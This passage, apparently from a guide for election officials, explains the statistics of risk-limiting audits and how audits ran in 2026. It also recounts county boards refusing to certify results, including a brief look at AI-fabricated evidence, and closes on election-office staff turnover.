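When the reported result is accurate, BRAVO needs an average of roughly 2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*² ballots, where *α* is the risk limit, *m* is the margin as a fraction of the votes and ln is the natural logarithm. *DiffSum* (2015) gives this approximation. At a 5 percent risk limit the numerator is about 6, so a 10-point margin needs about 600 ballots on average and a 1-point margin about 60,000. A more exact formula gives 608 for the 10-point margin.

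These are averages, so an office that pulls only that many ballots will often have to go back for more. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (2018) estimates that a sample of the average size is enough only a bit more than half the time. An office that wants roughly a 90 percent chance of finishing in one round needs a first sample two to four times as large, or 1,200 to 2,400 ballots at a 10-point margin.

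*ClipAudit* (2017) also points out a weakness in BRAVO. Its multipliers depend on the reported share, so if the true result is closer to a tie than to the reported result, the audit will usually end in a full hand count even though the right person won. For example, if the machines reported 60 to 40, each vote for the winner multiplies the number by 1.2 and each vote for the loser multiplies it by 0.8. If the paper ballots actually split 53 to 47, the number tends to shrink. The hand count is still useful because a seven-point error in the winner's share deserves an explanation, but the office has to pay for it.

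### Ballot comparison

A *ballot-comparison* audit checks each sampled paper ballot against its cast vote record. The voting system must produce a separate record for each card, and staff must be able to find the card that matches a given record. Colorado requires this method wherever the equipment allows it.

In a contest with 10,000 ballots and a reported margin of 1,000 votes, at least 500 records, or 5 percent, would have to be wrong to reverse the outcome. This is because one bad record can exaggerate the margin by at most two votes, when it credits the winner with a ballot marked for the loser. If the outcome were wrong, one randomly drawn ballot would have at most a 95 percent chance of missing all the bad records, two ballots would have at most a 90.25 percent chance, and 59 ballots would have less than a 5 percent chance. So if 59 ballots all match their records, either the reported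 winner won or the sample missed every bad record, which would happen less than one time in 20.

Auditors usually build in a small allowance so that one harmless error won't force a second round. With the standard allowance, they need about 2.08 × ln(1/*α*) / *m* matching ballots. At a 5 percent risk limit, that is about 62 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 620 for a 1-point margin.

Here *m* is the *diluted margin*, the gap in votes divided by the number of ballot cards in the pile, including cards that don't list the contest. Dilution can make a lopsided contest look close. In Boulder County's Republican primary for the 2nd Congressional District in June 2026, the winner led 7,475 to 4,754, a gap of 22 points. But most of the county's 100,423 ballots were Democratic, so the diluted margin was only 2.7 percent, according to Boulder County's *2026 Primary Post-Election Risk-Limiting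 Audit (RLA)* (2026).

The following figures assume a 5 percent risk limit, accurate results and a valid vote for one of two candidates on every ballot.

| Margin | Ballot polling (average) | Ballot comparison (no errors found) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 153 | 30 |
| 10 points | 608 | 61 |
| 5 points | about 2,400 | about 123 |
| 2 points | about 15,000 | about 310 |
| 1 point | about 60,000 | about 620 |

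When the margin *m* shrinks by a factor of ten, the comparison sample grows tenfold and the polling sample a hundredfold. The polling sample grows faster because every valid vote for the loser counts as evidence against the winner, and in a close contest almost half the ballots are votes for the loser. Among *n* sampled ballots, the winner should lead by about *m* × *n*, but chance alone moves the lead by about the square root of *n*. The lead can be distinguished from chance only when *m* × *n* is a few times the square root of *n*, so *n* must grow in proportion to 1/*m*².

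Ballot-comparison auditors look only for ballots that don't match their records, so a correctly recorded vote for the loser is not evidence that the reported outcome is wrong. If the outcome were wrong, at least a fraction *m*/2 of the ballots would be mismatched, where *m* is the margin as a fraction of ballots cast, and finding one would take a few times 2/*m* draws.

Some mismatches lengthen the audit more than others. At a 10-point margin, a ballot that the system recorded for the winner but that is actually blank adds about 13 ballots to the sample. One that the voter marked for the loser adds about 67, more than doubling the sample. A few misread ovals are therefore manageable, but a single swapped vote deserves attention even if the audit eventually passes.

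The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many an audit has to check. In one Colorado presidential primary, Alamosa County needed to check 27 of its 3,583 ballots for a contest with a 26.5 percent margin, according to a planning table from the Colorado Secretary of State. Adams County needed 24 of 82,933 for a 30 percent margin. A sceptic may reasonably find it absurd that a county checked only a few hundred ballots out of 100,000, and the clerk can answer that a sample this small can be enough because the ballots are chosen at random. A small office, though, has to check about as many ballots as a county 23 times its size.

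### Newer methods

Most elections are more complicated than a two-way race, and recent work has concentrated on auditing them with a single mathematical method. SHANGRLA, a framework by Philip Stark, the statistician who developed the idea of risk-limiting audits, breaks an outcome into simple assertions. To check that A beat B, the auditors score each ballot 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and ½ if it is blank. A won if and only if the average score across all ballots is above one half, as *You can do RLAs for IRV* (2020) explains. A race with five candidates and one seat needs four assertions, one for the winner against each loser. The auditors test them all on the same sample, drop each assertion when the evidence for it is strong enough, and stop when none is left. The same test works for ranked-choice contests, which need more assertions.

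ALPHA, also by Stark, fixes BRAVO's weakness with exaggerated margins. It updates its estimate of the winner's share from the ballots already drawn, whereas BRAVO uses the reported share throughout. In the example of 60 to 40 reported and 53 to 47 real, ALPHA's estimate would gradually fall toward the real share, and the audit could still confirm the winner without a full count.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the preparation. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) describes a method that lets auditors pick a ballot straight from a batch, read the number printed on it and look up the matching record. The method needs extra checks, such as confirming that no two ballots share a number, and each check uses up part of the risk limit. An office with a 5 percent limit might allow 1 percent for each of two preliminary checks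 and leave 3 percent for the comparison. The method is a poor choice for a county with a good manifest, but it might suit one whose batch counts are unreliable.

### Colorado, Texas and the cost

Colorado voters cast nearly 2.74 million ballots in November 2026, nearly 95 percent of them by mail, according to *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (Brown, 2026). Sixty-three of the 64 counties took part in the audit. The other, San Juan, already counts its few hundred ballots by hand. On November 19, Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the audit had confirmed the results and found no discrepancies caused by voting system errors, according to *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (The Denver Focal, 2026).

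Colorado says that no audit since 2017 has found a discrepancy caused by equipment not working as intended, and that none has led to a full hand count. Audits can still record discrepancies unrelated to the machines, because audit board members sometimes misread a mark or pull the wrong card. This record fits a reliable system, but it also means that Colorado has never carried out the full hand count, the last and most important step, under real conditions.

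Georgia's margin in the 2020 presidential election was about a quarter of a point. A ballot-polling audit would have needed a sample of roughly a million ballots, so the state decided to hand count all of its roughly five million. The count confirmed Joe Biden's win and found several thousand ballots that a few counties had left out of their original totals. The statistician Philip Stark has argued that it wasn't a true risk-limiting audit, because Georgia had not first established that its paper trail was complete and trustworthy.

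A 2021 Texas law required risk-limiting audits of statewide contests from September 2026, after years of pilots (Radcliffe 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). In November, officials rolled dice to choose ballots from the US Senate race, which Democrat James Talarico had won by about 12 points. A ballot-polling audit of a race with that margin needs a little over 400 ballots on average, even in a state as large as Texas.

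The Texas secretary of state's office says that 16 states use risk-limiting audits, but that count combines required, optional and pilot audits. Colorado, Rhode Island, Virginia and Nevada require them by law. Georgia and Pennsylvania run them under state rules or directives, while some other states let counties choose them or have only tried pilots.

Many of the remaining states hand count a fixed sample instead. Arizona, whose rules produced the Maricopa County hand count described earlier, expands the count in stages when the differences reach a set threshold. Justia's *Election Audit Laws* reports that the expanded count must continue until two full hand counts of a race agree. But the size of the starting sample doesn't depend on how close the race is, so the state can't say how likely the procedure is to catch a wrong winner. In Arkansas, officials have up to 60 days after a general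 election to select the places they will audit, and the results may already be official by then.

Staff time is the main expense in running an audit. Boulder's June audit covered 289 ballots and took a board of three Republicans and three Democrats one day, with help from county staff. At eight hours per board member, that is about ten minutes of board time per ballot, including introductions and paperwork. At the same rate, a comparison audit of a 1-point race at a 5 percent limit would take about 100 hours. A polling audit of the same race would take about 10,000 hours, so a full hand count would make more sense, since finding a single ballot in a box takes far longer than counting one.

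Equipment therefore matters more than hours of work. A county that can print a number on each scanned ballot and export a record for each card can audit almost any contest in a few days. Without those capabilities, close contests are very expensive to audit. The county also depends on its state for software, training and a well-run draw. Neither method helps much in extremely close local races. With a margin of 40 votes among 50,000 ballots, a comparison audit would need nearly 8,000 ballots, and a polling audit would need more than the 50,000 cast.

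### Did Colorado audit only the easy contests?

Boulder County's Republicans, whose canvass board member declined to certify the November results, complained on X that the audit "only covered races won by wide margins" (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). The complaint raises the questions of whether this was true and whether it matters.

The complaint is probably about right for the statewide part of the audit. Colorado's rule requires auditing at least one statewide contest in a general election, and the most prominent one, the race for governor, was not close, with the Democrat winning 61 percent of the vote. The rule also requires auditing at least one other contest in every county. The state publishes the list, so anyone can look up Boulder's other target contest and its margin. The county's reply would have been better if it had included both.

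Audits of earlier elections covered contests with both wide and narrow margins. In November 2025, Boulder's statewide target was Proposition MM, which had a diluted margin of 47 percent in the county, and the audit covered 93 ballots, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Boulder County Audit Report* (2025). In neighbouring Larimer County, the audit of the same election covered a county tax question with a margin of 3.6 percent, and the board examined 208 ballots. In the June 2026 primary, Boulder's targets included the Democratic contest for attorney general, where about 5 points separated the top two candidates in the county. The board found no discrepancies in 289 ballots. The same Republican member, David Brown, declined to certify that result too, which suggests that the margins are not his main objection.

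An audit of a landslide is as strong as an audit of a close race for the contest it covers. The sample is small because only a very large error could reverse the outcome, and very large errors are easy to find. But a small sample provides much less evidence about the other contests on the ballot. At a 3 percent risk limit, a contest with a 20-point margin needs about 36 ballots. Colorado's board reads every contest on each card it draws, so those 36 cards also provide some evidence about a 2-point race further down. But errors on as few as 1 percent of the ballots could reverse a 2-point race, and the chance that 36 random ballots would miss them all is about 70 percent.

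The Boulder Republicans' criticism of how the state chooses contests is fair if the county's local target was also lopsided. Colorado's audit law calls for more effort on close races. Closeness comes first in the rule's list of factors, but the list also includes the clerks' ability to finish before the canvass deadline. The secretary of state, an elected politician, makes the choice. Requiring every county to audit its closest contest, whatever its size, would remove that discretion. Auditing a contest with a 1-point margin at a 3 percent risk limit would take about 730 ballots, about two and a half times as many as Boulder got through in a day. Alternatively, the state could keep choosing the targets but publish the risk that the sample actually achieved for every contest.

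The criticism gives no reason to think that any result was wrong. Brown said he wasn't claiming evidence of wrongdoing. He had told The Colorado Sun in July that the county's election workers were "doing exactly what they’re supposed to do", and that his objection was to the state's procedures.

One of his suggestions would weaken the audit. He wanted workers to check the paper against the machines' scanned images, and not only against what he called a spreadsheet tally. But the election result is the sum of the cast vote records, and a record can be false even when its image is perfect. Comparing the paper directly with the records tests the data that produce the result. Staff can still use the images to confirm that they pulled the right card, as Colorado's rule allows.

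### What an audit leaves unchecked

The Boulder party's statement also listed custody, signature checks, system logs and software security as things the canvass board couldn't verify. Hausmann (2026) reports in *Local Colorado officials won't certify midterms, showing denialism's hold on GOP* that Brown added in November that the election management system might have vulnerabilities discovered after it was certified. Of these concerns, the audit addresses software best. If malicious code had changed enough votes to reverse a target contest, the paper ballots would disagree with the records and the audit would very probably find the discrepancy, even if nobody discovered the code. His worry about software is more justified for contests the sample doesn't reach.

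A risk-limiting audit doesn't check signatures or eligibility, because it draws only from ballots that the county has already accepted. In June, Boulder accepted 98,943 mail ballots and rejected 1,620, and a hand count can't show whether election judges judged each envelope correctly. Workers separate ballots from their envelopes to keep votes secret, so auditors can't trace a ballot back to check who cast it. Governor Mikie Sherrill of New Jersey said in July 2026 that the state had mistakenly registered 6,600 noncitizens and that hundreds had cast ballots, The Colorado Sun reported. A risk-limiting audit would have treated those ballots as valid because the paper matched the record.

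An office that wants evidence on signatures needs a separate check. It could draw a random sample of accepted and rejected envelopes and have a second bipartisan pair judge them without knowing the first decision. The disagreement rate would be worth publishing because it would give sceptics a specific figure to dispute, but it would measure consistency rather than accuracy, since two honest judges can both accept a skilful forgery.

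An audit can detect only some of the ballots that were never scanned. If they are in a box listed on the manifest, the number of cards won't match the number of records. If they are still in a forgotten drop box, neither the manifest nor the records include them, and the audit will pass. Only the drop-box log and the reconciliation of ballots against voters can reveal them.

A similar problem arises when voters use a touchscreen that prints their choices. An audit can confirm that the scanner read the printout correctly, but only the voter could have noticed if the printout didn't match their choices. Boulder had 458 such ballots in June, too few to matter in most contests, but some places use these machines for every in-person voter.

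The audit's result depends on custody of the ballots. If somebody replaced a box of ballots before the audit and also altered the matching records, the hand check would confirm the replacement. The audit board, which may include canvass board members, therefore starts by comparing the seals with the log. Because it can make this check, Boulder's claim that custody is beyond verification goes too far. But the board sees only the containers selected by the draw, and a matching seal shows just that the box has stayed shut since someone recorded the number. If the log has a gap, the office should say so before the draw and treat the audit as confirming only what the boxes now contain.

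### Whether audits raise trust

There is less evidence that audits restore confidence in elections, as supporters often promise, than that audits work. In *Trust in the Count* (2024), Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments with about 2,000 Americans, who read descriptions of audits that varied in who conducted them, how officials announced the results and how large a discrepancy they found. How the audit was run influenced people's confidence in the result more than what it found. This is encouraging for an office that reports a small error honestly, but it also means that a badly designed audit might reassure the public as well as a sound one if the right people take part.

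Experiments like this ask people about audits they have only read about, in elections they may not care about. In real elections, confidence in a count generally drops among people whose side has just lost. Georgia's 2020 hand count covered every presidential ballot and took place under a Republican secretary of state, yet false stories about that election still had an audience in November 2026. It is impossible to know how many more people would have believed those stories without the hand count, since people who quietly changed their minds don't post about it.

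Few people see an audit. Colorado's first audit dice roll, in 2017, drew so many people that officials held a lottery to choose who took part. In July 2026, only two members of the public wanted a turn, and office employees made up the rest of the line, according to The Colorado Sun. An audit still catches errors when nobody watches, but it can then persuade only people who hear about it from someone they trust.

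So the choice of messenger matters, as it did with corrections of false claims. In Texas, a Republican administration is auditing a race that a Democrat won, so if the audit confirms the result, the people announcing it will have no obvious reason to want it. A county can get some of the same benefit by inviting the losing campaign to send someone to the draw and the hand check, and by asking the party members on the audit board to explain to local reporters what they did. Boulder had three Republicans on its board in June, and they could vouch for the comparison whatever their colleague on the canvass board thought of the state's rules.

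## Certifying results when false claims are circulating

Colorado's audit confirmed the November 2026 results, but Republican members of canvass boards in six counties still declined to sign them. The results became official anyway because a majority of each board signed and one dissenting member cannot block certification. The certification vote is usually a local board's last chance to delay a result, so people who spread false claims have good reason to target it.

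### What the board's signature means

Courts in most states treat certification as a *ministerial* duty, meaning that the law sets out what officials must do and by when, and gives them no choice about whether to do it. A court clerk has a similar duty to record a jury's verdict, even if the clerk thinks the jury got it wrong. In 2022, Michigan voters amended the state constitution to define certification as a "ministerial, clerical, nondiscretionary duty" of each board and each individual member.

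Before certifying, board members can question the reconciliation and send mistaken totals back for correction. If county officials in Georgia discover error or fraud in the returns, the state's election code still requires them to compute and certify the votes "justly" by the original deadline, and to report the facts to the district attorney.

Disputes about who won are handled outside certification. A recount checks the tally again. An election contest is a lawsuit in which a candidate or voter tries to prove that errors or fraud changed the result. For congressional seats, the House and Senate have the final say over their own members' elections. In Arizona, a losing candidate can file a contest only after the canvass is complete, and then has five days to do so. A board there that withholds certification because it suspects fraud therefore delays the lawsuit that could prove it.

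North Carolina is a partial exception, because its election boards hear formal protests before the state issues a certificate to the winner. These disputes can still take months to resolve. In the 2024 state Supreme Court race, Republican Jefferson Griffin trailed by 734 votes and challenged more than 60,000 ballots. He conceded in May 2025, six months after the election, when a federal judge ruled against him.

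### The argument for refusing

The Boulder County Republican Party wrote that "certification implies confidence, and confidence requires verification," Robinson reports. Its board member, David Brown, complained that officials ask the board to accept assurances that somebody else has dealt with security. "In other words, 'trust us,'" he wrote, according to Hausmann. He was particularly concerned about the Albert sensor, which monitors a network's traffic for signs of an attack.

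Vickie Marquardt, a commissioner in Otero County, New Mexico, said in 2026, "I don't think it's right to certify something you don't think is right."

Colorado law tells a canvass board to confirm that the county didn't count more ballots than voters cast and that no precinct had more ballots than registered voters, and to certify the totals. It doesn't ask the board to vouch for software or network equipment, which, as Brown correctly says, the board can't inspect. A member who has seen the ballot comparisons and believes the totals are right can sign honestly while doubting the software.

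Officials sometimes weaken this reply by claiming too much. When Michigan's state board certified the 2026 election, Deputy Secretary of State Aghogho Edevbie announced "results that accurately reflect the will of the people" (Michigan Secretary of State, *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election*, 2026). That may well be true, but a canvass board doesn't establish it alone. If officials describe certification as proof that everything worked, they can't easily tell a doubtful board member that it only confirms the arithmetic. A more accurate announcement would say that the board has checked the totals against the records, and list who tested the machines, who checked the signatures and who ran the audit.

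A veto would also cause more harm than it prevented. If each board could withhold results until its members felt confident, either party could block an unwelcome result wherever it held a majority. Voters there would lose their votes without proof that a single ballot was wrong. Brown's complaint about the board's narrow powers is still legitimate to take to the legislature, which could give canvass boards more access to logs. A member can also put the complaint on the record at the meeting and still sign.

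### Otero and Cochise counties, 2022

Two counties in the Southwest tested the duty in 2022, and courts enforced it within days.

On June 13, the three Otero County commissioners, all Republicans, refused to certify the primary, citing debunked theories about voting machines. The secretary of state, Maggie Toulouse Oliver, a Democrat, asked the New Mexico Supreme Court for a *writ of mandamus*, an order telling officials to carry out a duty. The court granted it on June 15. On June 17, the legal deadline, the commissioners voted two to one to certify. Couy Griffin, who voted no, said he based his vote on a gut feeling, not evidence. Because the commissioners had met four days before the deadline, the court had just enough time to act.

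Marquardt was one of the two who changed their votes, but she said in 2026 that she would refuse again if she felt strongly about it (Rivas, 2026, *How rogue counties could help Trump and throw the midterms into chaos*). Rivas writes for Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer.

On November 28, the canvass deadline, the supervisors of Cochise County, Arizona, voted two to one to wait until December 2 to hear more about whether accredited laboratories had tested the voting machines. State officials had already told them that the accreditation was valid. Arizona lets a county postpone its canvass only if returns from a polling place are missing, and none were.

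The secretary of state, Katie Hobbs, sued the same day. The county attorney had warned the supervisors that a delay was illegal and refused to represent them, so they went to the hearing without a lawyer. On December 1, a judge ordered them to certify by 5 p.m. Two supervisors did, and the third, Tom Crosby, stayed away. The episode took three days and ended four days before the state canvass.

Two Republican supervisors in Cochise County voted to delay certification. If the state had certified without the county, about 47,000 votes would have dropped out of the totals. Because the county leans Republican, losing those votes would have given Democrats a US House seat and the post of state schools superintendent.

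Prosecutors later charged both of them. Peggy Judd pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in October 2024 and received probation and a fine. Crosby pleaded not guilty. Criminal cases take too long to get results certified by the deadline, but they give the next board's lawyer a concrete example to cite.

### Georgia's rules of 2024

Georgia's State Election Board tried to change what certification means. *Georgia State Election Board tests limits ahead of midterms* (Groves and Hallerman, 2026) describes how three conservatives who deeply mistrusted the voting system took control of the once quiet board. In August 2024 the board adopted a rule defining certifying as attesting to the results "after reasonable inquiry", without saying what an inquiry could involve or when it had to end. Another rule let county board members examine all the records created during an election before certifying it. In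 September the board added a rule requiring poll workers to count the ballots by hand on election night.

Supporters said that members who must sign a document should be able to look into it first. Opponents feared that a member could keep inquiring past the deadline, which fell six days after most elections.

Two judges settled the matter for that election in mid-October. Robert McBurney ruled in a case brought by Julie Adams, a Republican member of Fulton County's election board who had declined to certify that year's primaries. He held that no member may refuse to certify or abstain "under any circumstance". He said members who suspect fraud can ask for records and tell the district attorney but can't act as "investigator, prosecutor, jury, and judge". Two days later, Thomas Cox threw out seven of the state board's rules, including the two on certification and the one on hand counting.

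About ten weeks passed between the first rule and those rulings. The Georgia Supreme Court did not permanently strike down four of the rules, including the same three, until June 2025. Lawsuits over rules therefore take much longer than orders to a single county, and an office that receives a new state rule in August may not know by election day whether the rule is valid.

The dispute has since moved to who sits on the boards. Fulton County's Republican Party wants the Democratic-controlled county commission to accept its nominees, one of whom has twice refused to certify results. The state's Supreme Court heard the case on October 14, 2026, and the justices seemed sceptical, according to Wickert (2026), in *Battle over Fulton County election board reaches Georgia Supreme Court*. It is reasonable to keep someone who has broken the law off a board, but a majority that can reject the other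 party's nominees could also use that power to choose members who won't challenge it.

### Refusals after the 2026 midterms

The six Colorado counties were Arapahoe, Boulder, Douglas, El Paso, Gunnison and Jefferson. Colorado requires only a majority of a board's members to sign. Secretary of State Jena Griswold certified the statewide results on November 27.

Some members' reasons were easier to answer than others. Brown gave a long statement. Rich Wyatt, the Jefferson County party chair, said he couldn't get a question answered but didn't say what it was. Robert Downey of Arapahoe County gave no public reason, and after the summer primary he had told people, "I don't need to give you an answer." Robinson reports no reasons from the other three.

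The clerks had little patience left, partly because members had also refused to certify in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Molly Fitzpatrick, Boulder's clerk, called the refusal a "political stunt" and an insult to the bipartisan election judges. Amanda Gonzalez, Jefferson's clerk, made the more useful point that neither party had raised a concern about the legitimacy of the outcomes. A member who suspects an error can name the precinct and ask staff to check it. None of the six seems to have publicly identified a wrong total.

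Opponents of certification also lost in Washoe County, Nevada, where commissioners approved the canvass by three votes to two, according to 2 News Nevada's *Washoe County commissioners vote to certify election results* (2026). If one commissioner in the majority had switched sides, the board would have refused to certify. Commissioner Jeanne Herman had voted against every certification between 2020 and the midterms, including that of her own re-election, Rivas reports.

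Justin Heap, the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, skipped the canvass meeting and held his own press conference about early-ballot data, according to Wirtz (2026) in *Maricopa County board and recorder clash over election canvass meeting*. The county's supervisors certify the results, so his absence couldn't stop certification.

*Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies midterm election results* (CBS News, 2026) reports that all 83 county boards in Michigan certified and that the state board followed unanimously on November 23, although some members of the public questioned the election at the meeting. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, thought the lack of large protests showed that the public had rejected conspiracy theories, according to *Americans done with election conspiracy theories, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes says* (Beck, 2026). That conclusion is premature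 because Democrats won many of the year's major races by wide margins, and people have less reason to fight over a landslide. A close presidential race would be a much harder test.

The federal government sued to block certification of Alaska's US Senate results if the Republican incumbent lost, and a judge dismissed the case just before the election (Wang 2026, *Judge tosses Trump's attempt to block Alaska Senate results*). Pressure on election offices can therefore come from the federal government as well as from local activists.

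### When the certified total is wrong

Lucas County, Ohio, is the best example for people who think boards certify results too readily. Its board certified results on November 23 that left out 2,567 ballots, then amended the totals on December 1. Secretary of State Frank LaRose ordered the recount to go ahead, and on December 4 the board voted unanimously to certify the updated results, with the Democrat ahead, according to AP's *Election board in Ohio county certifies updated results in race* (2026).

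LaRose, a Republican, said the evidence pointed to "numerous protocol failures that led to an accidental underreporting", and that the state would follow any evidence that pointed elsewhere. The Republican candidate, Edward Schimmel, said he would wait for the recount, the state's review and the documents he had requested before deciding what to do. Both men treated the startling reversal as something to check through the procedures that exist for that purpose.

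The county corrected its certified result in 11 days, so a signature doesn't make an error permanent. The episode also suggests that a board member with doubts should ask staff to compare stored ballots with counted ones. That comparison would have exposed the gap, while refusing to sign on November 23 out of general mistrust would have left the ballots uncounted and the cause unknown. Every canvass board should have the comparison before it votes.

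### Whether AI-made evidence has played a part

No refusal described here is known to have rested on AI-made evidence. The Otero commissioners relied on old theories about voting machines, the Cochise supervisors questioned laboratory paperwork, and Brown said he wasn't claiming any evidence of wrongdoing. The public record has gaps, since several of the Colorado members didn't explain themselves, and a member could have been swayed by a fake clip without mentioning it. Even so, officials can refuse to certify without forged evidence or any stated reason.

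Fear of AI was part of one certification dispute in 2026. On October 27, the Republican Party of Potter County, Texas, asked a federal court to stop the state from certifying until workers had counted every ballot by hand. The complaint objected that some counting machines contain Chinese-made parts, according to Winger (2026), in *Potter County, Texas, Republican Party Files Federal Lawsuit*. The party also argued that AI, foreign interference and hacking made the state's audits inadequate.

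Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, a Trump appointee, dismissed the case on November 24. He called the hacking argument "speculation layered on speculation" and found that the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury of their own, as Rivas (2026) reports in *Trump-appointed judge tosses Texas GOP lawsuit seeking to block election certification*. By then the party had added to the suit a congressional candidate who had lost by about 70 percent to 27. It had also changed its main argument to differences in how counties investigate mismatches between the number of voters and the number of ballots, citing a preliminary difference of more than 4,000 ballots in Harris County, which includes Houston.

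Fabricated evidence could affect future certification disputes in three ways.

Fabricated evidence could serve as a pretext for refusing to certify. Where certification is a ministerial duty, neither a rumour nor a perfect forgery legally excuses a refusal. A forgery would be more useful politically, because a member who holds up a convincing video looks conscientious rather than stubborn, at least until somebody checks it. It could also matter legally under a rule like Georgia's "reasonable inquiry", since a clip that surfaced on the morning of the meeting could justify a long investigation. The Georgia rulings therefore protect against fakes too, though nobody wrote them with AI in mind.

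A fake could also pressure members who would otherwise sign. Many boards have three to five members, so an attacker may need to sway only one or two. In November 2020 the two Republicans on the four-member board in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, voted against certifying, then changed their votes that evening after hours of angry public comment. President Trump then telephoned them, and the next day they tried, too late, to take their votes back. None of this involved AI, but a cloned voice could now imitate such a call, and a false video could bring a crowd to the meeting or threats to a member's home.

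The third effect would be on the courts. The Potter County case ended after four weeks because the plaintiffs couldn't point to any harm in their own county. A forged machine log from Potter County might have supplied that evidence. Judges generally accept the specific facts in a complaint as true at an early stage, so a detailed forgery could keep a case going past the point where this one failed. The county would then need witnesses and perhaps an expert while the state's deadline approached. Judges can punish lawyers who file claims without a reasonable check, which discourages careless forgeries more than skilful ones. Even the weak case made work for Potter County, which by November 9 was asking the court to dismiss it, according to Rice (2026), *GOP lawsuit demanding hand count of Texas ballots should be dismissed*.

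### Preparing the board

Much of the protection comes from decisions the office makes before any claim appears. The certification meeting should take place at least two working days before the legal deadline, as it did in Otero County but not in Cochise County. That leaves time for staff to check a late claim and for a court to step in if the board refuses to certify.

About two weeks before the meeting, the county's lawyer should send every board member a short memo explaining their duty to certify, the deadline, the corrections the board may make and the penalties for refusing. Members should also receive the draft reconciliation, with a request to send questions in writing three days before the meeting. The office should answer each question in writing and read the answers into the record. If Jefferson County had done this, Wyatt would have had his answer or the public would have known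 what he asked.

Members also need a rule for material that reaches them privately. A member who receives a clip, a document or a phone call about the count should pass it to the office and disclose it at the meeting, without trying to judge whether it is genuine. Members should verify calls from party leaders or state officials by calling back on a known number, as poll workers do.

### A claim that arrives the night before

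Suppose the board meets to certify the results at 10 a.m. on Monday, and the legal deadline is 5 p.m. on Wednesday. At 6 p.m. on Sunday, someone posts a video that appears to show a worker carrying a ballot box out of the back door of the counting centre on election night. By 9 p.m. it has 200,000 views, and friends have sent it to two board members.

The deputy clerk logs the claim. Two people who didn't work at the counting centre that night check it, one from each major party. The board members stay out of the investigation so that they can weigh its findings. The checkers compare the door and box shown in the claim with the real ones, pull the custody log and seal numbers, recalculate the hash of the camera file for that hour and call the staff who were on shift. By 9 a.m. they have written a page covering the claim, the records they checked, what they found and what they still don't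 know.

The page should also state how many votes the claim could affect if it were true. If each box holds at most 800 ballots, losing one could reduce a candidate's total by at most 800 votes. Swapping its contents could change the margin by up to 1,600, because each swapped ballot takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. If the closest race in the county has a margin of 2,300, neither event could change any winner. The comparison doesn't excuse a missing box, but it shows the board how urgent the problem is. As with any clip, staff shouldn't treat a detector's score as a finding.

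At 10 a.m. the chair reads the page aloud, takes public comment and calls the vote. If the check isn't finished, the board can adjourn until Tuesday, but not beyond Wednesday. The right step then depends on what the checkers have found.

| What the check shows | What the board does |
|---|---|
| The claim is false | Certifies and attaches the written finding |
| The claim is unresolved, but the ballots, voters and custody records agree | Certifies on time, lists the open question, and refers it to the police, prosecutor or state election office |
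| The returns contain an error that staff can fix before the deadline | Corrects the totals first, publishes the change and its cause, and then certifies |
| Ballots or returns are missing and staff can't finish in time | Uses any extension the law allows, or asks the state election office or a court for a short one |
| An error comes to light after certification | Amends the totals through the procedure in state law and tells every candidate affected |

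The board should correct errors before certifying only when they are in the returns themselves, the numbers it is about to sign. Wyandot County's leftover test votes were such a case, since staff could identify and remove them. When some voters are suspected of being ineligible, the board usually can't tell which ballots they cast, and the question belongs in an election contest.

A member may still object that 15 hours is too short to investigate a serious allegation, and that is often true. But the duty to certify doesn't require the board to declare the video false, and the board should state in its written finding if the question is still open. Certifying also starts the period for filing a contest, in which a judge can order people to testify and have sealed boxes opened.

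### Going to court

An election office may need to go to court before the certification vote as well as after it. In some states, only a court can authorise staff to open sealed ballot containers outside a recount or audit. If opening a box in front of both parties is the quickest way to answer a false claim, the county's lawyer should ask for that order immediately. A judge may also be able to grant extra days to certify when ballots really are missing.

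If a majority refuses to certify, the state's chief election officer or attorney general will usually file for the order, and candidates and voters often can too. They should file the same day, as Hobbs did. The petition can be short because the main facts aren't in dispute: the law set a deadline, the returns were complete, and the board voted no. State lawyers can draft most of it before the election and leave blanks for the county and date. Rivas quotes a warning from the group Protect Democracy that refusals cause delay particularly when state officials and candidates aren't ready to respond quickly.

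A small county should decide in advance who will represent the board and who will represent the clerk if certification is disputed. The county attorney normally acts for the board but may have told it not to refuse to certify, and the clerk may need to give evidence against it. Cochise County's supervisors learned on the day of the hearing how hard it is to find a lawyer to defend a position their own attorney had called illegal.

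After a refusal to certify, the clerk sends certified copies of the returns, the meeting minutes and the written finding on the claim to the state, and keeps the ballots sealed. She also tells the public that the vote totals haven't changed and gives the date by which she expects a court to rule.

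## Planning staff, money and outside help

Election offices need staff to log threats, call back suspicious callers and write up findings for the canvass board, and the people who know how to do this are leaving more often than they used to. The longest record of departures is *Election Official Turnover Rates from 2000-2024*, by the Bipartisan Policy Center and the political scientists Joshua Ferrer and Daniel Thompson. It identifies the chief election official in 6,290 jurisdictions at every national election since 2000 and counts how many jurisdictions had a different official four years earlier.

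Turnover among election officials rose from 28 percent in 2004 to 39 percent in 2022. An update put it at 40.9 percent for 2024, the highest in at least 25 years, according to States Newsroom's *Turnover among election officials reaches new high, report finds* (2025). The rise began long before 2020. If the earlier trend had continued, turnover would have reached about 36 percent by 2024, so only around five of the 13 points added since 2004 appear to be above that trend. The recent jump was sharpest in jurisdictions with at least 100,000 voting-age residents, where turnover rose from 31 percent in 2018 to nearly 46 percent in 2024.

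The series misses some turnover. It counts one change even if several people have held the job in between. In Michigan, it covers the county clerks, not the city and township clerks who run most of the voting.

*Turning the Tide on Turnover*, from the political reform advocacy group Issue One, reports that half the counties in 11 Western states lost at least one chief election official between November 2020 and November 2025. Turnover in the West looks ordinary, because at the national pace about 48 percent of offices would change hands in five years.

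As a result, the share of chief officials with at least six years in the job fell from 60 percent in 2006 to 47 percent in 2024. Even so, three in five of those who ran the 2024 election had already run a presidential election in the same place.

### Why officials leave, and whether it harms elections

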